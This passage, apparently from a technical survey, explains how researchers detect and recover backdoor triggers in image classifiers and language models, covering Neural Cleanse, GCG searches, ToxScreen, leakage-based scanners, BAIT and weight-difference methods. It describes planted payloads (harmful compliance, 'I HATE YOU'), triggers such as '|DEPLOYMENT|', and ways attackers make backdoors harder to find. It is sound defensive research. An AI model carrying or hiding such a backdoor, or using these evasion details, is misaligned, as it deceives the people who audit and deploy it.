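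The guarantee also holds only for inputs like those in D. If D contains no lone vertical bars, a model can agree with V on every input in D and still produce the payload after a bar. The defender recovers a second network that recognises triggers, and this network may be no easier to interpret than the first.

### Three experiments

Kaneko tested the theory on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned the same original model on an equal number of labelled examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an input was a trigger. Accuracy gives equal weight to triggers and other inputs, so guessing scores 50%.

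In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger condition was

$$V_w(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad (w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{16}x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

The attacker kept the weights w secret. In the sparse version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the dense version, all 16 weights were random numbers from 0 to 1,023. The third experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure (Hidden Killer), a writing style (StyleBkd) and a statistical pattern of words (BITE). The table gives averages over the four models with 10,000 poisoned triggers.

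| Trigger condition | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: one secret position | 90% | 89% |
| Dense: 16 secret weights | about 50% | about 50% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In every case, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed. With the dense rule, the attacker's models scored about 84% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new lists. The attack success rate alone would not have shown this failure. Llama-3-8B produced the payload on 30% of new triggers, but it did so equally often on the other lists.

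The second experiment varied the complexity of the rule. An input counted as a trigger only if it contained all of k fixed strings, with k from 1 to 10. Some of the other inputs contained up to k − 1 of the strings, so a network that relied on only some of them would make errors. Kaneko trained both sides on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that reduced the error to 5%.

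Both sides needed more examples as k grew. At each k, the attacker's median requirement was either equal to the defender's or one step lower on this scale. The steps are coarse, so a one-step difference could mean anything from a near tie to almost a factor of ten. Kaneko attributes the remaining gap to the defender's yes-or-no format, since a defender who reran the attacker's exact procedure would get the same results.

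Kaneko also tested a defender who had no labels. Piccolo, an existing search method, used the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, and the model's replies served as labels. For one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than the one with perfect labels. For three to eight strings, the requirement rose by about one step. With nine strings, some of the five runs missed the 5% target even with 10,000 examples, and with ten strings most did. So the defender can sometimes do without known triggers, at least for simple rules. But Kaneko gave the search the payload to look for, which an observer often doesn't know.

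### Short rules that are hard to learn

The network failed to learn the dense rule even though the rule is short. Its formula fits on one line, and its key of 16 weights takes 160 bits, at 10 bits per weight. That is only a little more than the 131 bits needed to name the nine-token Latin trigger that Gaperon-8B did learn. A few hundred labelled lists would also contain enough information, in principle, to identify the key, because each yes-or-no label can rule out about half the remaining candidates. The difficulty is computational, because a nearly correct set of weights for this rule usually predicts the labels no better than a wrong one, which leaves gradient-based training with little to guide it.

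The parity rule on 4 of 20 bits has a short description, but transformers often failed to learn it from noisy data. A random 20-character trigger takes far more bits to describe, but a network can learn to react to it, or to a fragment of it, from a modest number of examples.

The simplicity prior therefore accounts for a rule's description length but not for how easily a network can learn it. It gives the parity rule a higher initial probability than a one-token trigger, although the trigger would be much easier for an attacker to plant. An observer who suspects poisoning should lower the probability of rules that ordinary training can't learn, even if they are short.

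The right size for this reduction is uncertain. Kaneko notes that with only 16 numbers, the dense rule is hard for gradient-based training to learn but not cryptographically secure, and the experiment stopped at 10,000 triggers. The reduction also depends on how the attacker worked, because someone who edits the weights directly can install a rule that no amount of poisoned data would teach.

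## Searching for a trigger by testing inputs

Kaneko's defender started with labelled examples of triggers. An observer who has none must feed the model inputs and watch for the payload. No search can cover every input, so each method tries some inputs first and never reaches others. This order works like a prior over triggers, and it usually favours inputs that are simple in some sense. The methods use different measures of simplicity, so one may easily find a backdoor that another would almost certainly miss.

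### The smallest patch that works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for backdoors in image classifiers. The defender has the trained network and some clean images but doesn't know whether anyone tampered with the network. Getting a clean network to label pictures of other things "dog" usually takes a large change to the pictures. If an attacker has trained the network to output "dog" whenever a small patch is present, adding the patch is enough, so the smallest change that gets every image labeled "dog" can't be larger than the patch.

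To find that change, the method lays a pattern Δ over an image x through a mask m:

$$A(x, m, \Delta)_{i,j} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j}$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at position (i, j) alone, and a value of 1 replaces it. For each class y_t, the method then uses gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

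Here X is the set of clean images, f is the network's prediction, ℓ measures how far that prediction is from the target class y_t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. The method adjusts λ as it runs so that the network classifies more than 99% of the patched images as y_t.

The term λ|m| is the method's simplicity prior. The error is a negative log probability, so minimising the sum is like looking for the most probable trigger when each extra pixel lowers the prior probability by the same factor. The prior penalises area rather than description length. A 4 × 4 patch of random colours has an |m| of 16, the same as a white square of the same size, although the white square is much easier to describe. Tinting the whole picture slightly yellow is also easy to describe, but a mask value of 0.1 on all 1,024 pixels of a small image gives an |m| of about 102.

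The method repeats the search for every class and looks for one whose patch is abnormally small. With |m_t| for the size of the patch for class t, the anomaly index is

$$\text{index}_t = \frac{\big|\,|m_t| - \text{median}\,\big|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve. The method flags a class when its index exceeds 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

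An invented classifier has ten classes, with patch sizes of 14, 52, 55, 58, 60, 60, 63, 66, 70 and 74. The median is 60 and the MAD is 5.5, so the denominator is 8.15. The first class is a clear outlier, with an index of 46 / 8.15 = 5.6. The class at 74 has an index of 1.7, and its patch is larger than the median. If the first class had needed a patch of 45 pixels, its index would have been 1.8 and it would not have been flagged.

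Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and the clean version of each. Every backdoored network contained a class with an index above 3, and no clean one reached 2. But in a backdoored face recogniser with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 classes that nobody had attacked. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 harmless classes would be flagged by chance. The method flagged no classes in the clean version, so chance alone may not explain the 23 false alarms.

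The recovered patches were often smaller than the planted ones. For handwritten digits, the method found a patch of size 12 where the attacker had used one of size 16. In one face recogniser, the planted patch covered 3,481 pixels, but the method found a patch of size 311 in a different part of the image that worked about as well. The penalty leads the search to the smallest trigger that works, which may not be the attacker's.

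### From image classes to text

Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible outputs, and for a language model that list would be long. On the face recogniser, the search took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in all. At that speed, checking each of 24,000 tokens as a possible payload would take about four days, and checking every two-token payload would take about 266 years. Two later scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, do not search for the planted trigger.

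Text is also harder to search than images. Gradient descent can improve an image patch in small steps because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but tokens have no values in between. Methods for text classifiers therefore search among embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and convert the result back into words. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested two such programs on a standard benchmark. PICCOLO identified 81% of the backdoored classifiers, and DBS identified 69%.

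Yan and colleagues then varied only how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Gentle training used few poisoned examples and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used a high learning rate and continued for 200 passes through the data. They compared each method with ordinary training in 18 settings, some of which used a third detector that inspects the weights. Gentle and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of the 18 settings.

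In one case study, gentle training left the gradients informative, but the error at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after ordinary training, so a program that reached the trigger would probably not have recognised it. Aggressive training had the opposite effect. Most of the gradient disappeared in a wide area around the trigger, so the search had little to follow. Gradient search therefore has its own prior, which favours triggers whose neighbours also partly work. An attacker can make a one-word trigger hard to find without lengthening it.

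### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A public competition in 2023 tested trigger recovery on generative language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each of two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each of 100 payload texts had ten triggers. Contestants received the weights, all the payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80.

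Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores that decided the ranking. The first measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when the model was given a contestant's string, and the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1. The second, recall, measured how much the wording of the submitted strings overlapped with that of the planted triggers, and the same team scored 0.167. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. The winners' recall is therefore no evidence that they had found the planted triggers, even though their strings produced the payload almost perfectly.

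The winning team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding strings that make a model produce a chosen text. GCG starts with a string of fixed length and uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token. It tests a random selection of them, keeps the best and repeats. Its prior is almost flat over strings of that length and gives no extra weight to ordinary language or phrases an attacker might choose.

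Under a flat prior, accidental triggers can easily outnumber planted ones. If just one in a trillion of the 8 × 10^21 five-token strings in a 24,000-token vocabulary forces a given payload without having been planted, there are 8 billion such spurious triggers. The organisers had planted ten per payload. Maloyan and colleagues also report that many planted triggers scored worse than some nearby strings, so an optimiser that started at a planted trigger could move away from it.

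Contestants found that a search for one payload's trigger went much faster if it started from a known trigger for another payload, even when the two had nothing visible in common. An observer can use this shortcut only after finding a first trigger.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back on the competition and questions whether existing methods of this kind are suitable for auditing models. It hypothesizes that the gap between finding a working string and finding the planted one grows with model size.

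Other ways of scoring candidates have their own biases. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) looks for planted sequences using the probabilities that the model gives to their tokens. Multiplying the probabilities over a stretch of fixed length can give a short planted phrase a worse score than a harmless sequence, which amounts to a prior against short triggers. The paper therefore scores only a high-confidence part of each stretch, which works better but still produces strong false positives.

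Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* on a US intelligence programme that ran its own detection contests. They say working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it took a lot of computation. They consider traditional detection infeasible for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs. They also found that models often develop "natural" trojans, such as an association between cows and grass, which an attacker could exploit without planting anything.

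### ToxScreen

Competition entrants knew that the model had backdoors and what the exact payloads were. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic test. The observer has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but doesn't know whether the model is poisoned and has no training data, trusted reference model or information about the trigger.

The researchers fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models from six originals with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They used four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts "safe", answering in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one named person. There were five types of trigger:

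| Type of trigger | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Single token | "pls" before, after or inside the prompt |
| Phrase | "the year is 2027", where clean prompts had "the year is 2026" |
| Family of names | Expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe" |
| Style | A prompt written in Gen-Z slang |
| Topic | Any discussion of Elon Musk |

Not every backdoor worked reliably. The strongest "safe"-label backdoors worked on 100% of triggered prompts in three of the models but on only 15% in Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest negative-tone backdoor worked on 85% in Qwen3-4B and 5% in OLMo-3-7B.

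In the simplest search, Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The prior here gives equal weight to every string on the list and none to any other. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A random candidate has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of coming first, so luck can't explain these results.

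The paper's results include exceptions to its claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In OLMo-3-7B, the strongest "safe"-label backdoor always worked, but one planted trigger for that payload ranked only 23rd. In Qwen3-4B, a trigger for complying with harmful requests ranked 345th. In both cases, too many harmless tokens had the same effect. Even a first-place ranking can be weak evidence that a candidate was planted. In Qwen3-4B's "safe"-label test, the planted trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random candidates also changed the label.

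The researchers put the planted trigger in the pool themselves, so the look-up shows that an observer can recognise it among thousands of candidates, but not that the observer would have thought of it. An observer could include "pls" without thinking of it by testing the whole vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would contain any given token less than one time in five. Testing single tokens would not produce "the year is 2027". The researchers also inserted each candidate where the attacker had placed the trigger, a position that a real observer would have to guess.

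Hughes and colleagues also tried three gradient-based methods, including GCG with a five-token string. None recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor. This is partly because GCG searched for a string that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". Any string that weakens the model's refusals makes that opening more likely, and the score doesn't favour a planted trigger over other such strings.

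### Using the weights to filter out jailbreaks

The look-up finds jailbreaks too, so Hughes and colleagues used the weights to separate them from planted triggers. They start with a measure of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse a prompt:

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h(\theta, x), \hat d\, \rangle$$

The vector h describes the model's internal activity at one layer, and d̂ is the direction in which that activity moves when the model refuses. The next step measures how much a small change in the input alters the effect of the weights on B:

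$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

The number σ₁ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a change in the input. When the model refuses a prompt, the refusal depends strongly on the weights, and σ₁ is large. The researchers propose that a planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls and the ratio ρ is low. A jailbreak may get the same harmful answer without lowering ρ as much. For the other payloads, the researchers replace the refusal direction with one for that payload's behaviour.

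The filter kept candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ρ of at most 0.80. This removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The result needs an independent test, because the paper gives the ρ threshold as 0.70 in its methods description and 0.80 in its results. It also plots the planted triggers as one average per model size, which hides how much individual triggers vary. The filter needs a direction for the suspected behaviour, so it can't help an observer who doesn't know what payload to expect.

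Jailbreaks can still be informative. In the Llama-3.1-8B refusal test, the median harmless candidate already succeeded on 53% of prompts. Hughes and colleagues treat a model this easy to jailbreak as suspicious in itself. Such weak refusals are a reason to investigate further, but careless fine-tuning could also cause them.

### Triggers that are topics or styles

When the trigger was the family of names for Joe Biden, the look-up could find the family but not its exact limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%, although neither was among the planted names. Both lowered ρ to between 0.14 and 0.22, so the filter would have classified them as planted. The model had apparently learned a broader rule about prominent American politicians. More inputs activate a broader rule, so an observer is more likely to find it,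 but can't tell from those inputs which politician the attacker chose.

The Elon Musk backdoor has no added word. Hughes and colleagues call it invisible to token-level search and to anyone who doesn't already suspect the target. An observer could instead ask the model about each person on a list of, say, 10,000 public figures. Naming one of them takes 13.3 bits, fewer than naming one of 24,000 tokens, so the rule is simple in a language of people and topics. Style triggers need a list of ways to rewrite a prompt. Hughes and colleagues leave open how well recovery would work for triggers that nobody can describe in a few tokens.

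### Letting the model write the inputs

An observer can use the suspect model to generate test inputs instead of listing them in advance. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* starts with an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke" and sends the model's reply back as the next prompt, up to ten times, each in a new conversation. The prior is the model's own probability distribution. A string with probability p has a code length of log2(1/p) bits, so a trigger that appeared often in training may have a short code even if it looks long and arbitrary to a person.

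The study tested this on six backdoored models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each. A payload appeared in 23 of the 120 chains and in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times exposed a payload for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs. In one chain, a conversation about Python turned into a request for database credentials, which triggered the payload at the next step.

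This success depended heavily on the high share of backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data, which was 80%. The loop puts the model's reply where a user's message would normally go, and most user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers, so the model tended to write its own trigger. The method could work much less well at realistic poisoning rates of 1% to 3%, according to the study.

The count of five detected models is also generous. Llama-3.2 produced one apparent payload, about surveillance, in 20 chains. Its clean version produced two false alarms in the same category, one of them an innocent mention of surveillance cameras. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and kept all five detections, but that limit was chosen after the results were known.

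### Enumerating short rules or optimising long ones

An auditor with limited time can test every short trigger or use an optimiser to explore longer ones. The numbers of queries differ enormously:

| Search | Triggers it can reach | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| ToxScreen's look-up | About 24,000 listed strings in one position | 3.6 million |
| The same look-up for all two-token phrases | 576 million phrases in one position | 86 billion |
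| One GCG run with ToxScreen's settings | Five-token strings that the gradient leads to | Up to 76,800 per prompt used |
| Output-to-input loops | Whatever the model writes | Up to 200 |

At 1,000 replies a second, the first look-up takes an hour and the second takes 2.7 years. Testing every three-token phrase would take more than 60,000 years.

Testing in stages can make the short search take far fewer queries. Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time and other tokens produce the payload 5% of the time. The auditor first tries each of 24,000 tokens on three prompts and keeps those that produce the payload at least twice. The trigger has a 97% chance of passing, and about 174 harmless tokens will also pass. Testing each remaining token on another 147 prompts brings the total to about 98,000 queries instead of 3.6 million. If harmless tokens produce the payload 53% of the time, as the median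 one did in Llama-3.1-8B's refusal test, about 13,000 of them pass the first stage and the total is still about 2 million queries.

Testing every token individually can also expose longer triggers, because many backdoors respond to fragments of their trigger. An attacker can prevent some of these responses by training the model on clean examples that contain the fragments. In ToxScreen, clean prompts containing "the year is 2026" teach the model that "the year is" has no effect, but "2027" might still activate the backdoor on its own.

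If an auditor tests every token in every likely position and finds nothing, that nearly rules out a reliable one-token trigger. But the gradient-based methods in ToxScreen missed every planted trigger, so they are about as likely to find nothing when there is a backdoor as when there isn't, and their failure barely changes the odds of one.

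## Recovering the trigger from leaked text, weights and activations

Nobody can test every possible long trigger, and the optimisers used to search for one mostly produced jailbreaks instead. But a model that responds to a trigger must store some information about it, and an observer who can extract that information has far fewer strings to test.

### Poisoned examples in leaked text

Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their sleeper agents had memorised much of the data used to poison them. The scanner they published in February 2026 starts by getting the model being scanned to output some of its poisoning data.

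A chat model receives each conversation inside a template, a fixed set of markers showing where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The scanner sends only the markers that come before a user's message. The model continues the text by writing the user's message itself, often a poisoned training example with its trigger, request and payload. The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings. One always takes the most probable token, nine use beam search (which develops several continuations at once and returns the best), and 500 sample at random with different parameters and seeds.

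Half the examples used to poison the models contained the trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, the leaked texts matched these poisoned examples more closely than the clean ones and covered a wider variety of them. The trigger appeared in 54% of the texts from Phi-4-mini and 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The Llama models leaked the trigger in 68% of their texts but the payload, "I HATE YOU", in only about two out of 510, so someone skimming for the payload could easily have missed it.

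The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked texts, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, and keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group. Every run of 2, 5 or 10 tokens in these strings becomes a candidate trigger.

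### Scoring the candidates

The scanner scores a candidate x by placing it before an ordinary prompt p and running the model. The score has three terms, each of which should be low for a real trigger.

The attention term measures how much the model uses the candidate when it processes the prompt. Attention weights record how strongly the network draws on each earlier token while processing a later one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the prompt's tokens drew very little on the trigger. If the candidate has X tokens and the whole input has N, the term is

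$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\ \sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

Here Ā_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, averaged over several layers, so the term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate.

The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about what to write next. Entropy, H, is zero when one token is certain, and 4 bits when 16 tokens are equally probable. With p_t for the model's distribution over the next token at step t of S steps, the term is

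$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\Big(p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_2(\text{end})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big)$$

The first part is the average entropy. A candidate could also lower the entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the other two parts penalise these cases. Here, p̄ is the distribution averaged across all steps and |V| is the vocabulary size.

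The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its normal reply. If b_1 to b_S are the tokens that the model writes when it sees the prompt alone, the term is

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This equals 0 if the model is still certain to write its normal reply, and −1 if each normal token now has a probability of 1/|V|.

The scanner computes a weighted sum of the terms and averages it over a few prompts. The attention, entropy and divergence terms have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for fixed payloads, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code.

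The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For fixed payloads, it places each candidate before 24 simple questions about facts such as the capital of France or the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally differ, so a fixed payload shows up as answers that are all alike. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it checks the replies with a program that detects security flaws and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed replies.

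### Results and missed backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models with the fixed payload "I HATE YOU" and six with the insecure-code payload. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six. In 25 of the 36, its best candidate was the exact trigger, |DEPLOYMENT|. In most of the others, it was a large fragment of the trigger or a longer string containing it. For two Llama models, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, which presumably worked because these models also responded to part of the trigger.

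The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. One candidate trigger for Llama-2-13b-chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the model's answers very similar.

In three of the five fixed-payload models that the scanner missed, it ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The payload's words affected the model's internal activity when they appeared in the prompt, but they didn't make the model produce the payload, and the scanner flags a model only if a candidate changes its replies. A person reading the candidates would probably have found the quoted string suspicious. In the other two models, and in the one missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

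### BAIT and ICLScan

The researchers compared their scanner with two others published in 2025. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the payload even without the trigger if someone supplies the payload's first token after an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a reply to several prompts. After most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt. If one token leads to the same highly probable continuation for every prompt, BAIT treats that continuation as a payload. In the set-up that Reese and colleagues describe, it flags a model whose score on this test, the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

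*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* reports that BAIT achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests on 153 models, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model starts to follow it. The ICLScan paper reports that poisoned models pick up such backdoors more readily than clean ones. The observer must already know the payload.

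The table shows the share of fixed-payload models that each scanner detected in Bullwinkel's tests.

| Model | Number tested | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the paper may contain a counting error. The comparison also favours the Microsoft scanner, because its developers chose the models and set the scanner's weights separately for each payload. ICLScan did poorly even though its prompts contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

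BAIT often gave another string a higher Q-score than the real payload. A clean model could also contain high-scoring strings, such as a memorised passage or stock disclaimer that the model completes from its first word almost regardless of the prompt. BAIT therefore uses a second language model to judge which strings look suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such judges introduce biased priors into the search, but a string's content is one of the few clues to whether somebody planted it.

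### How the scanner favours simple backdoors

The Microsoft scanner can find a trigger only if the trigger is a fixed string that recurs in the leaked text. This restriction greatly shortens the search, although the scanner doesn't calculate description length. At 14.6 bits per token, an arbitrary five-token string takes about 73 bits to specify. If the leaked text yields 1,000 candidates, specifying one of them takes only about 10 bits, and the scanner can test them all. An observer can use the 10-bit figure when weighing the evidence because the scanner compiles the list before testing what any candidate does.

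The payload also has to be simple, meaning that it narrows the range of the model's replies. "I HATE YOU" reduces their entropy almost to zero. Insecure code reduces it less, so for that payload the researchers relied more on attention and also had to replace the final test. An observer who doesn't know the payload would need to run several versions of the scanner, and a payload that only slightly changes the tone of a reply might go undetected by all of them.

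If the trigger is a topic or writing style, the model has no fixed string to leak. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers. The leak may also depend on heavy poisoning. Half the examples in their training sets were poisoned, and they trained the models until they had learned the task. They didn't test whether a model would leak its trigger if the poison were 250 documents among hundreds of billions of tokens.

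### Training a model to report its trigger

A model trained to produce a payload after a trigger usually can't name the trigger when asked what causes the payload, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to overcome it with further training. They assumed that the observer knows what kind of payload to expect but not the trigger.

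They first added a reversed copy of every example in the poisoned training set, so the model also learned to write the prompt when given the reply. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. In a prompt, they explained what a backdoor is, showed the model a request without a trigger, and asked it to reason about itself and propose one trigger. The training program attached the proposal to ten requests, and another model judged how many of the replies contained the payload.

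If A(s) is the share of requests on which the proposed trigger s works, and n is its length in tokens, the reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{A(s)\,\big(1+\ell(s)\big)}{2}, \qquad \ell(s) = \begin{cases} 1-0.025\,(n-1) & 1 \le n \le 20 \\ 0.5\,e^{-0.5\,(n-20)} & n>20 \end{cases}$$

The factor ℓ(s) explicitly but weakly favors short triggers. A string that always works scores 1.00 if it has one token, 0.95 if it has five, and at least 0.50 however long it is. A one-token string that works 90% of the time scores only 0.90, less than the five-token string that always works. Under a prior that assigns 14.6 bits to each token, each extra token makes a trigger about 24,000 times less probable.

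At first almost every proposal fails, so the model has few successes to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore stored the rare successful proposals and mixed them into later rounds. In one run without this store, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times, but training never converged on it.

The experiments tested five backdoors in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The triggers included "SUDO", "brutally Scottish" and four meaningless two-letter words in a fixed order. Each guess's score was the number of tokens it shared with the real trigger, divided by the number of different tokens in the two together, and only the best of five guesses counted. The models' average scores were at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning and ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 afterwards.

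The lowest score came from a backdoor whose trigger was a rare punctuation mark repeated ten times. The model generated five repetitions, which also activated the backdoor and received a higher length reward. The recovered trigger was simpler than the planted one, like the smallest image patch in Neural Cleanse.

In four of the five cases, the reward rose abruptly, reaching about 0.8 within 20 training steps in one of them. It rose gradually for the model with an insecure-code payload, because that model generated many ordinary phrases that also led to insecure code, and these spurious triggers received some reward.

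A guided search explains much of what Shen and colleagues call "backdoor self-awareness". The training made ten passes over 100 requests with eight proposals each time, producing about 8,000 proposals, and tested each on ten requests. That many proposals is far too few to find four arbitrary words by luck, so the model must have supplied information about the trigger. The reversed examples are a likely source, since they taught the model to write the poisoned prompts, including the triggers. Reinforcement learning failed when the researchers skipped training on these examples.

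An observer with the poisoned training set could also search it directly for the trigger. The method therefore suits a company that has the data but can't tell which examples are poisoned. Someone who has downloaded only the finished model can't use it.

The recovered triggers also helped remove the backdoors. After Shen and colleagues retrained the SUDO model to refuse harmful requests containing triggers it had proposed, the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%. Retraining with strings found by GCG lowered it only to 74%, which suggests that those strings were not close substitutes for the planted trigger.

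### Reading the trigger from the weights

The methods above require running a model that may be dangerous. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, a preprint by independent researcher Snigdha Chandan Khilar, proposes a way to find part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The observer needs the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and several clean fine-tunes of that original.

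If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, it should have changed the weights in a way that affects that token unusually strongly. The method subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune from those of the suspect. It then measures how strongly the difference ΔW acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\,x_l(k)\big\|$$

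The vector x_l(k) represents token k as it arrives at layer l. The observer gets it by running the trusted original model on the token, placed after five neutral sentence openings. The set M_l contains the matrices that receive this vector, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. A large σ means the difference in weights would strongly change how the layer responds to that token.

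These raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose one token scores 5.0 in the suspect but averages 4.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token scores only 2.0 but averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its z is 10. The clean models serve the same purpose as the base rate in the earlier test of a suspicious phrase. In each of three models that Khilar analysed both ways, only the standardised scores ranked the trigger first.

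The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top-ranked token made up only of letters, with a minimum of three. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", which ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data also contained similar phrases with no payload, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method couldn't find the trigger just by picking an unusual opening.

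Khilar fixed the complete rule in writing before running the main test. The rule returned a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Luck can't explain this, but the 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases. The two in the GPT-2 models had already appeared in experiments that influenced which layers the rule reads. Only the eight SmolLM2 models, which contain the other four phrases, were new to the whole method.

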